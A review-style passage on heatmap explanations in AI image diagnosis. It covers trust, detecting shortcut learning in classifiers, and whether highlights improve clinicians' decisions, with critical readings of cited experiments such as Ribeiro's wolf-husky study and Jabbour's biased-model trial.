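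### Disagreement, trust and changed decisions

Experts can recognise a misplaced highlight more easily, but this may not change their decisions. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 UK radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. The radiographers looked at X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders and recorded whether and where they saw an abnormality. They then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap from a ResNet-152 classifier, followed by the classifier's answer, "pathology" or "no pathology".

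The radiographers judged the heatmap in 144 cases where they had seen an abnormality. They disagreed with it completely in 66 of these (45.8%), agreed partly in 46, and agreed fully in 32. Yet the classifier's answer matched the most common diagnosis among the radiographers on 26 of the 30 examinations. Someone who rejected the answer whenever the heatmap looked wrong would therefore have rejected many answers that these experts considered correct.

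The radiographers rated their trust from 0 to 5 after each heatmap and again after seeing the classifier's answer. The more they agreed with a heatmap, the more they trusted the system (correlation 0.58). Trust was less strongly correlated with agreement with the answer (0.37). The exact size of the first correlation is uncertain because the paper reports it for 645 ratings but also says images without an abnormality were excluded, which left only 144 judgements of the heatmaps.

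Trust had almost no relationship with whether the radiographers said they would change their diagnosis. They said "yes" in only two of 216 responses and "maybe" in 35. This may be because experts rarely change a diagnosis once they have committed to it, or because these radiographers seldom had a reason to, since they fully disagreed with the classifier's answer in only 23 responses. The experiment shows that trust was lower when heatmaps were misplaced, but not whether misplaced heatmaps would lead doctors to reject correct answers. The diagnoses treated as correct also came from the radiographers, so some of the heatmaps they disliked may have marked something real.

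People's trust may also depend more on the answer than on the reasons for it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using written reasoning and no highlights. Each of their 800 participants saw one image, a description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning and the moral verdict it led to. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers left some chains unchanged and altered the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

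Participants said whether they saw an error in the reasoning, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
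| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust and agreement with the verdict had a correlation of 0.82. This is consistent with people trusting a system because they like its conclusion, but the experiment can't establish what caused the correlation. Noticing a flaw could lower both ratings, and people who disagree with a verdict may search harder for flaws. Asking the two questions consecutively may also have made the answers more alike.

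The reasons did affect trust when people noticed something wrong with them. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, average trust was 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who did not, which is close to the 3.23 for unchanged reasoning. But people often miss flaws, especially missing steps, and then trust the system about as much as if the reasoning were sound.

This may or may not carry over to highlights. People can notice a heatmap on the shoulder at a glance, but they have to read a paragraph to find a contradiction in it. A highlight can also leave out something necessary, such as the second lung when the answer is "no pneumonia", and people may overlook this as easily as a missing step. Moral verdicts, unlike diagnoses, may have no agreed fact to check them against. The radiographers' trust followed the heatmap more closely than the answer, which suggests trained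 people who know where to look may give visual evidence more weight.

### Reading a highlight carefully

A careful reader should conclude more from a highlight when its diagnostic value is higher, and that value differs between systems. Users can seldom determine it themselves, but a developer can measure it by checking where highlights fall in cases with known answers, then tell users the result.

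When a heatmap's placement is informative, how much it should change a doctor's confidence also depends on how sure the doctor was beforehand. With the earlier rates of 80% and 60%, a doctor who was 60% confident in the answer should drop to 43% after seeing a misplaced heatmap, while one who was 90% confident should drop only to 82%.

Even these adjustments can be too large, because doctors judge the heatmap by their own reading of the X-ray. A doctor who mistakes a patch of collapsed lung for pneumonia will think a heatmap over that patch is well placed. If the model has made the same mistake, its heatmap will seem to confirm the diagnosis, even though the same patch misled both the doctor and the model. A heatmap that highlights the area the doctor suspected is therefore much weaker evidence than a second opinion on what that area shows.

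The reader therefore has to examine the highlighted region itself. It helps to look for the visible feature that would distinguish the model's answer from the most likely alternative. For the bird that the model called a lorikeet, this meant checking for the blue and orange pattern, because the heatmap covered the whole bird and did not isolate this pattern.

The reader also has to look outside the highlighted region, particularly when the model's result is normal. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the four cancers that the system missed had no boxes around them, so a doctor who examined only the boxed regions would miss all four.

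## Using highlights to decide whether to trust a model

A hospital considering a model to read X-rays has to judge the model as a whole, including how it will do on future patients. A good record on past cases is not enough, because a model can get them right by relying on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not evidence for it. If the model's heatmaps repeatedly highlight something irrelevant, the hospital might discover the shortcut before it harms anyone.

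### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave the best-known demonstration in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

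The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions. Three judges read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

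| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights helped the students find the shortcut, but at least one student who noticed it must still have trusted the classifier, since 25 named snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

The experiment has no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without highlights, so some of the change may come from a second look or from taking the repeated question as a hint. It also did not test a reliable classifier, so it cannot rule out that highlights make people suspicious of every model. The flaw was also easy to spot, because the students already knew about shortcuts, snow is easy to recognise, and both mistakes pointed to it.

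### The argument for distrust

The reasoning from a misplaced highlight to distrust of a model needs four premises:

1. The highlight is faithful, so the model did use the highlighted region.
2. The region is not evidence for the label.
3. The cue will fail on the images that people later give the model.
4. The viewer notices the region and understands what it implies about the model.

The first three conditions give the viewer a reason to distrust the model, but the viewer will act on it only if the fourth also holds. Ribeiro and colleagues designed their experiment so that all four were likely to hold, but any of them can fail.

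A highlight can suggest a shortcut that the model does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted shortcuts in the training data for some of them. For one shortcut, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a classifier had learned the tag, they added it to X-rays the classifier had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the pre-puberty class. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut they tested.

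They then took classifiers that had not learned to rely on the tag, made heatmaps for images containing it, and compared these with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. On their measure of visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The scores ran from 0.41 to 0.81 across four kinds of heatmap and three sets of images. The heatmaps therefore often marked the tag when they should not have, and a buyer who trusted them might have turned down a good model. They did not test Grad-CAM, so its false alarm rate could be higher or lower.

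Deciding whether a highlighted region is evidence takes knowledge of the subject. Any doctor can say that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with a child's age. Snow is less clear, because if wolves in some area turn up on snow more often than huskies do, snow is some evidence for "wolf" there. It then matters whether people will use the classifier anywhere else.

Suppose the snow classifier sorts 100 photographs, half of wolves and half of huskies, in three places.

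| Place | Wolves on snow (of 50) | Huskies on snow (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training photographs came from | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Somewhere snow is equally common behind both | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| A district known for sled racing | 20 | 40 | 30% |

A classifier can do well on test data from the same source as its training data but much worse on data from elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues describe one that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism partly by clues such as headers and authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of messages from the same collection but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. A version trained without many of those clues scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose by accuracy on the original collection would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web. People recruited online, who were not experts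 in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier when they saw side by side which words each had relied on.

Some shortcuts do not lower a model's accuracy in tests. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote the computer scientist Jenna Wiens on data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on such data could learn that being female means a lower risk. If the hospital tests the model on its own records, which contain the same missed diagnoses, the model will look accurate for as long as doctors keep missing them.

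A heatmap may also give a viewer nothing to notice. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. A scanner can affect the whole image, so a heatmap may have no particular spot to mark.

### A right answer from a bad model

A person can distrust a model and still be right to accept some of its answers. Where the training photographs were taken, 45 of the 50 animals on snow are wolves, so a ranger who can't tell the animals apart should accept the snow classifier's answer of "wolf" there. In the sled-racing district, only 20 of the 60 animals on snow are wolves, so the same answer is more likely to be wrong.

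The ranger's decision about one photograph depends on what is in it and where it came from, but a decision to adopt the classifier covers all the places where people will use it. If the classifier gives the right answer but the highlight is on the snow, the ranger can have a good reason to reject the classifier without having any reason to reject that answer.

A highlight can also give people a reason to trust a model that answered wrongly. Ribeiro and colleagues show a photograph in which a well-known image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The highlight covered the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They argue that this should increase a person's trust in the classifier, since the mistake was reasonable. Even so, someone who needed to know which kind of guitar it was should not have accepted the answer.

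### Recommending faulty models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people use this kind of evidence to make decisions about a model. The 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the breed the classifier had predicted and a heatmap, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from three gradient-based methods: the plain gradient for each pixel; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture; and Integrated Gradients.

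The classifiers had different faults, which the researchers had introduced on purpose.

| Fault | Median rating with Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 and 3 |
| A shortcut in the background | 2, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1, 2 and 1 |
| Random weights in the top layer | Participants rejected the classifier |
| Dogs of breeds missing from the training data | Participants did not recommend the classifier |

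Participants were least decided about the classifier that relied on a shortcut. Most said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because the breed names were wrong, and seldom mentioned the heatmaps.

This is a problem for using highlights to judge a model, because people can spot wrong labels without them. A model that relies on a shortcut can name every breed correctly as long as the shortcut holds, and then the heatmap may be the only warning. The median rating of 2 for two of the three methods suggests that the warning had some effect, but everyone saw heatmaps, so there is no way to tell how people would have rated the same classifier without them.

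The heatmaps did not cause the hesitation about shortcuts. In a separate test, the researchers trained a classifier on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It could tell pictures of sky from pictures of bamboo 97% of the time with no animals in them, and heatmaps from most of the methods they tried emphasised the backgrounds. Heatmaps were much less useful for spotting wrong training labels. A classifier that had learned the wrong label for a picture produced a heatmap similar to that of a classifier that had learned the correct one.

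Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may have relied on the breed names because they know what dogs look like. Someone who can't check the answers might pay more attention to the heatmaps, or might just accept the answers.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The students who looked at wolves were not told about snow, but two mistakes among the ten photographs nearly revealed it. A 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues varied what participants knew by telling one group about possible shortcuts and telling the other group nothing. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.

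Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the model's answer, some saw TCAV scores, and some saw no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, with warning | Faulty classifier, with warning |
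|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The paper correctly concludes that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to clearly reject the faulty classifier, but heatmaps did make some difference. Without an explanation, these participants rated the two classifiers equally. With heatmaps, they rated the faulty one a point lower, moving from recommending it to being undecided, which might be enough to make a careful company investigate further.

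The warning did not make heatmaps more useful. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, and TCAV can reveal a shortcut only if someone has already listed it as a concept to test. Medians on a five-point scale are also a rough measure. People given a warning but no explanation rated the faulty classifier higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

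The kind of shortcut mattered too. Besides the tag, the researchers used stripes and a blurred background. When an image contained the tag or the stripes, heatmaps of a faulty classifier usually marked them. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it. A heatmap over a background could mean that the classifier responded to the blur, the colours or some object there, and people are least likely to think of the blur.

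A heatmap also can't mark a tag on an X-ray that has none. To imitate a user who has never seen the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from the faulty and sound classifiers on untagged images. For three of the four methods, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But a buyer with one model has no sound classifier to compare it with, and a difference between two heatmaps would not show that a tag was the cause.

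*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for how well explanation methods do this. A good score would mean that the shortcut leaves a trace in the explanations. A person needs that trace to find the shortcut but may still miss it.

Results from one shortcut are a poor guide to results from another. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, and the paper calls for other kinds of explanation to supplement heatmaps. Because heatmaps show only where the evidence was, a person who saw the wolf highlights would probably conclude that the classifier used snow. They would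 expect it to label a husky on pale sand correctly, but it might well label it a wolf, because any light background at the bottom of the image could have the same effect as snow.

Judging a model may be one of the better uses for heatmaps. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 experiments and found that heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answers or detecting its biases, than in tasks about the image, such as naming what it shows. In tasks about the AI, heatmaps usually helped only when the AI's answer was wrong.

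### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Clinicians have to diagnose the patient and, at the same time, judge whether the model is fit to help. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

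Each clinician started with two patients and no AI, then saw six patients with the AI's ratings of the three diagnoses. A ninth patient came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. For three of the six patients, the ratings came from a deliberately biased model. One biased model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and Malcom and Smith report that its heatmaps highlighted low bone density. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), another was biased towards heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat.

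| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it, and most of the loss remained when clinicians saw heatmaps. A clinician who recognized the bias and ignored the model should have returned to about 73% accuracy. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and that difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have had no effect or may have undone as much as two-thirds of the harm, but they are very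 unlikely to have undone all of it.

Most of the loss came from patients who did not have the disease in question, according to The Hospitalist. We would expect this if clinicians believed a model that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps showed the model focusing completely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on it. One likely reason they didn't is that nearly 67% of the participants, according to Healthcare Dive, were unaware that models could be systematically biased. These participants may have taken a strange heatmap for a glitch, or for a clue that the model had found and they had missed.

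The heatmap also left clinicians a lot to work out. They had to see that the colour lay on bone, connect thin bones with age, guess that the model was treating age as proof of pneumonia, and then discount its rating. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". But old age does raise the risk of pneumonia, and high body weight raises the risk of heart failure, so a clinician could have understood the heatmap perfectly and still thought it reasonable for the model to use these cues. The model was biased because it relied on them too heavily, and a heatmap does not show whether the degree of reliance is reasonable.

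The researchers suggested that clinicians might need more practice with explanations, and that written ones might work better than images. The X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the second idea, because doctors accepted more wrong suggestions with text than with heatmaps. Training is more promising, but the researchers didn't test it. Their participants were also younger than average and answered an online survey rather than working on a ward. They were not specialists in reading images, and radiologists might have caught more of the errors.

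### Many images or one patient

The students noticed the snow, but the clinicians mostly missed the bias, although their heatmaps were supposed to be just as obvious. The two groups had different tasks. The students saw ten pictures at once and only had to say whether the classifier was any good and how it worked. Each clinician saw three patients with biased ratings, one at a time, while also working on a diagnosis.

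A developer is closer to the students' position and can look at many more images. Suppose a shortcut affects one image in ten, and a person who sees the heatmap for an affected image has a 50% chance of noticing the shortcut. The chance of noticing it on any one image is then 5%. Over 10 images it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and over 100 images it is more than 99%. These figures assume that each image gives an independent chance of noticing. That is too optimistic for something like blur, because a person who doesn't think of blur at first may still not think of it after seeing many more images.

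Seeing many images also guards against false alarms. If a sound model has an odd heatmap for one image in twenty, a developer who checks 100 will find about five, probably odd in different ways. Sixty heatmaps that all cover the snow would suggest a real fault. A clinician who sees one odd heatmap can't tell whether it is an isolated oddity or part of such a pattern.

Nobody has time to look at thousands of heatmaps, so the choice of images matters. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that picks a few examples that together cover as many of the model's important cues as possible. In their experiment with text, people who saw these examples were much better at picking the sounder classifier than people who saw random ones. They left the problem open for images, where it is harder to tell whether patches in two pictures show the same cue.

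A developer who suspects a shortcut has better tests than looking at more heatmaps. They can paste the tag onto images without one and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did, or collect photos of huskies on snow and wolves on grass and see how the classifier labels them. Either test measures how much the model depends on the cue, and a hospital could reasonably ask for the results before buying the model. If the developer wants a heatmap, Adebayo and colleagues advise making it for an image that contains the suspected cue and for the label associated with that cue, since other heatmaps may show nothing unusual.

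These experiments with people used models that choose from a short list of labels or diagnoses. Vision-language models are harder to check because they answer open questions and can use a different shortcut for each kind of question. Two of the 2026 studies described earlier audited such models by covering or removing findings on chest X-rays. These audits need no heatmap, but when a model still answers correctly without the finding, they don't show what it used instead. To find out, an auditor still needs a guess to test, and heatmaps from many images are one source of guesses.

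## Whether highlights improve joint decisions

Doctors who see a model's diagnosis with a heatmap may do better than doctors working alone, but the diagnosis could account for all of the improvement. Researchers therefore need to measure how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, how well people do with the model's answers, and how well they do with both answers and highlights. The effect of the highlights is the difference between the last two.

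Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, measured all four. They recruited 1,058 people online and divided them into groups that guessed the ages of people in photographs. Every group in the table that received help saw guesses from the same neural network. One group also saw that network's heatmaps, which mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. Another group saw heatmaps from a faulty network, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background indicated the person's age. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

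| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.0 |
| Network alone | 8.5 |
| People with the network's guesses | 8.4 |
| People with the guesses and the network's own heatmaps | 8.0 |
| People with the guesses and heatmaps from the faulty network | 8.5 |
| People with the guesses and random heatmaps | 8.7 |

The network's guesses reduced people's average error by 1.6 years. Adding the network's own heatmaps reduced it by another 0.4 years, to 8.0, but this difference and those between good and bad heatmaps could be due to chance. Chu and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of one year, so they could have missed a benefit of a few months. However, the average error was also 8.0 years in a group that saw no heatmap but was given a name and a picture for the network.

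Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. The group with the network's own heatmaps appeared to achieve this, since 8.0 is below both 10.0 and 8.5, but the margins of error overlap with the network's. The group with no heatmaps also did slightly better than both the people alone and the network alone.

Highlights can improve a person's decisions without producing complementary performance, in which the person and model together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time alone, 80% with a model's answers, and 85% with the answers and highlights, while the model alone is right 90% of the time. The highlights add five percentage points to the doctor's accuracy, but using the model alone would still lead to fewer errors.

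### What 68 experiments found

Of the 68 experiments in Müller's review, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps had some benefit in 26 of these (55.3%), made no difference to at least one result in 33 (70.2%) and did some harm in 14 (29.8%). The counts add up to more than 47 because heatmaps can help in one condition of an experiment and do harm in another.

The review counted a benefit in one condition the same as a benefit in every condition, so the first figure does not mean that heatmaps usually help. The review also set no minimum standard of quality. Only 52.9% of the 68 experiments reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, so some of the benefits and harms may be noise.

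The task seems to matter more than the kind of heatmap. Heatmaps helped people judge the model mostly when it was wrong, but helped them judge the image mostly when the model was right.

The earlier example of the husky on snow shows why the two tasks might differ. Because of belief projection, people asked to predict whether the model will recognise the husky will usually expect it to. A heatmap that highlights the snow gives them a reason to expect an error. When the model is right, they already expected that, so a heatmap can only confirm their view or make them doubt it.

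A heatmap that highlights the snow does little to help someone name the animal. Even if they realise the model is wrong, they still have to work out what the animal is. A heatmap that highlights a feature separating huskies from wolves helps more, and a model is more likely to have used such a feature when its answer is right.

The evidence is weaker for tasks about the image. It comes mainly from the experiment with ten ophthalmologists and from four studies in which people learned to tell similar categories apart. In two of those four, people had to predict the model's answers, which the review elsewhere counts as a task about the AI.

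Heatmaps consistently helped people learn. In two studies, people who saw them as feedback during training were more accurate in a later test. In a third study, one kind of heatmap helped experienced chess players choose their moves, while two others led them to choose worse moves by marking too few or too many positions. Müller concludes that heatmaps are useful when people can tell what they are looking at once they know where to look.

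If so, heatmaps should be most useful when people are searching for something. Older research on visual inspection supports this. Correct highlights consistently improved people's performance, and misplaced ones could make it worse than having no highlight. The review excluded highlights that researchers had made by hand to imitate a model's, and several search experiments because they could not separate the heatmap's effect from that of the AI's answer. Its discouraging results for image tasks are therefore weak evidence about searching.

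People who saw heatmaps usually did no better than the model alone. In the few experiments where they did better, the heatmaps may not have been the reason, because people sometimes improved as much without heatmaps or with deliberately uninformative ones.

### When people can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. In their example, a model answers whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only the answer "yes" must either trust it or solve the maze. If the model also highlights a route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the answers that pass and spend their effort on the rest.

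Even a poor model can help if people can tell when it is right. Suppose a model correctly identifies only 10% of pictures from among 1,000 categories, but its explanations let people tell which of its answers are right. A person who is 80% accurate alone accepts those answers and classifies the other 90% of pictures without help, which raises their accuracy to 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. Someone who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

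Both people accept every right answer and reject nearly every wrong one, yet one ends up far more accurate than the other. Fok and Weld therefore recommend judging a display by the pair's final accuracy instead of by appropriate reliance. They also object to calling reliance inappropriate whenever the accepted answer turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the model's answer when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

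Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanations did not let people verify the model's answer. The person and model together did better than either alone in only three of these 24, and in those three they also did so when the person saw just the model's answers and confidence scores. In the other five results, where people could verify the answer, the person and model together did better than either alone in all five.

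The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. Making that judgement before running the experiment would be a stronger test. Only three of the 29 results involved classifying images, though the maze study also used a marked path as a highlight.

If the argument is right, highlights should help with the question "Where is the nodule?" A nodule is a small, rounded spot in the lung. Finding one can mean searching a whole scan, but a radiologist can quickly check a highlighted box for one. The check can confirm a nodule but can't rule one out. If the box is empty, the model was wrong about that spot, but there could still be a nodule elsewhere.

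A stroke study gives some evidence that highlights help. In *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, ten readers looked for an unusually bright artery, which can be a sign of a clot. Their average AUROC rose from 0.72 without the model to 0.81 with it. But because the comparison was with unaided reading, it does not show how much of the gain came from the highlighted region and how much from knowing the model's conclusion.

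The argument implies that highlights should help little with the question "How old is this face?" A person cannot tell whether someone is 48 or 55 from a heatmap over the wrinkles around their eyes. Participants in Chu and colleagues' experiment reported examining the highlighted areas, including wrinkles in particular places, but could not use what they saw to make better guesses.

Many medical questions combine the two. A radiologist can see that a box contains a nodule but may not be able to tell whether it is cancer.

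Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If a model reaches its answer from the whole scan and then draws a box around a real nodule, the box is unfaithful, but the radiologist can still use it to confirm that the nodule is there. Faithfulness matters more when deciding whether to adopt the model, because an unfaithful box could hide the model's reliance on a shortcut.

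### Experiments with medical readers

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) studied a judgment that is hard to verify by eye. Four radiologists judged whether each of 200 breast lesions was benign or malignant. All the lesions were BI-RADS 4, a category for suspicious findings, and biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant. The researchers cropped each mammogram to the lesion, so the radiologists already knew where to look.

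The radiologists first judged the images unaided and were right 75.0% of the time. With heatmaps from a ResNet-50 classifier, they were right 75.3% of the time. When they also saw the model's answer and its certainty, their accuracy rose to 77.8%, a statistically significant gain over working unaided.

This last step added the model's answer as well as its certainty, and nobody saw the answer without the heatmap. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether certainty made the difference, or whether the heatmap contributed once radiologists had the answer. The heatmap results are also inconsistent. The paper reports that radiologists with heatmaps detected 76.3% of malignant lesions and correctly cleared 76.7% of benign ones. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 76.5%, which doesn't match the reported accuracy, so one of the three figures must be wrong. But 55% of the changes radiologists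 made after seeing only the heatmap were mistakes, so a real gain from heatmaps seems unlikely.

The radiologists and the model achieved complementary performance. Based on its reported error rates, the model alone was right about 73% of the time, less often than the radiologists alone. Each radiologist changed about 21 answers over the session. Nearly two-thirds of those changes were correct, for a net gain of about six correct answers in 200 lesions.

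Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) also showed heatmaps before answers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. The 94 participants, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, each looked at three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. The model had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21.

| Examinations | Accuracy before any help | After the heatmap | After the answer |
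|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap made almost no difference overall. With each decision weighted equally, rather than each examination, accuracy fell slightly, from 52.7% to 51.6%. Heatmaps made participants significantly less accurate when there was an abnormality, and did not help them even when the model was right. One reason may be that participants had to interpret the heatmap before they knew the model's answer. As with the retinal photographs, warm colours alone do not show whether the model found anything wrong.

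By the time of the later gain, participants had seen the answer together with the model's percentage confidence, and had looked at the images several times. The experiment can't separate the effects of the answer, the confidence percentage and the repeated viewing. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, which may have made fractures harder to see.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain with heatmaps than either of these experiments did. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time.

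Because the heatmaps always came second, practice and memory could explain part of both improvements. The radiologists may also have worked out the model's answers from the heatmaps. One version of the model made seven errors on a test set of 912 images, so a radiologist who always agreed with a model that accurate would be right about 99% of the time.

The paper's 912-image test set also came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. If the radiologists saw this set, the improvement from 96.7% to 99.9% amounts to about 29 images per radiologist, which could all have come from one patient's scan.

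*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used the same order. Six intensive-care doctors looked for air around the lungs, first without help and then immediately afterwards with heatmaps. A fairer design would show some doctors the heatmaps first and include a group that sees the software's answers without heatmaps.

Two larger experiments described earlier did include groups that saw only the model's answers. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, heatmaps made no significant overall difference for the 85 doctors and students. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which had 457 clinicians, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher with heatmaps when the model was not deliberately biased, but that difference could be due to chance.

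Effects this small are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 77% between two separate groups, researchers would need about 7,000 independent readings in each. They would need fewer if the same people read the same images with and without highlights, but most medical studies are far too small even for that. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review of earlier studies, which averaged 8.3 participants and had at most 21.

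*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on endoscopy experiments with a larger group of 274 medical professionals from across Europe, who diagnosed each case before receiving help from a simulated AI. This design can show whether a professional and the AI together do better than either alone, but measuring the effect of a highlight would still require a group that sees only the AI's answer.

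### Trust, accuracy and time

Explanations can raise people's trust in an AI while their decisions become slightly less accurate. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether software had correctly aligned a flat medical image with a 3D scan. Adjusted for how common each kind of AI error would be in practice, their accuracy was 54.7% alone, 71% with an AI's answers, and 68% with explanations as well. Participants still gave higher ratings for trust and helpfulness when they saw explanations. They often missed the AI's errors with or without explanations.

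The reverse happened in the 2025 radiography experiment. The model's answers made both students and qualified radiographers more accurate, but average trust in each group fell by 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5 during the experiment. Losing some trust was reasonable, since the model was right on only 57% of examinations. A manager who looked only at the trust ratings might have dropped a system that was helping, or asked for changes that made people trust it more than they should.

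Even experts' opinions of a heatmap are a poor guide to its effect. Three of the four radiologists in the breast lesion experiment valued the heatmaps as a check on the model, although the heatmaps had not significantly improved their accuracy. They also said that a plausible heatmap with a certainty of 70–80% led them to revise their first decision.

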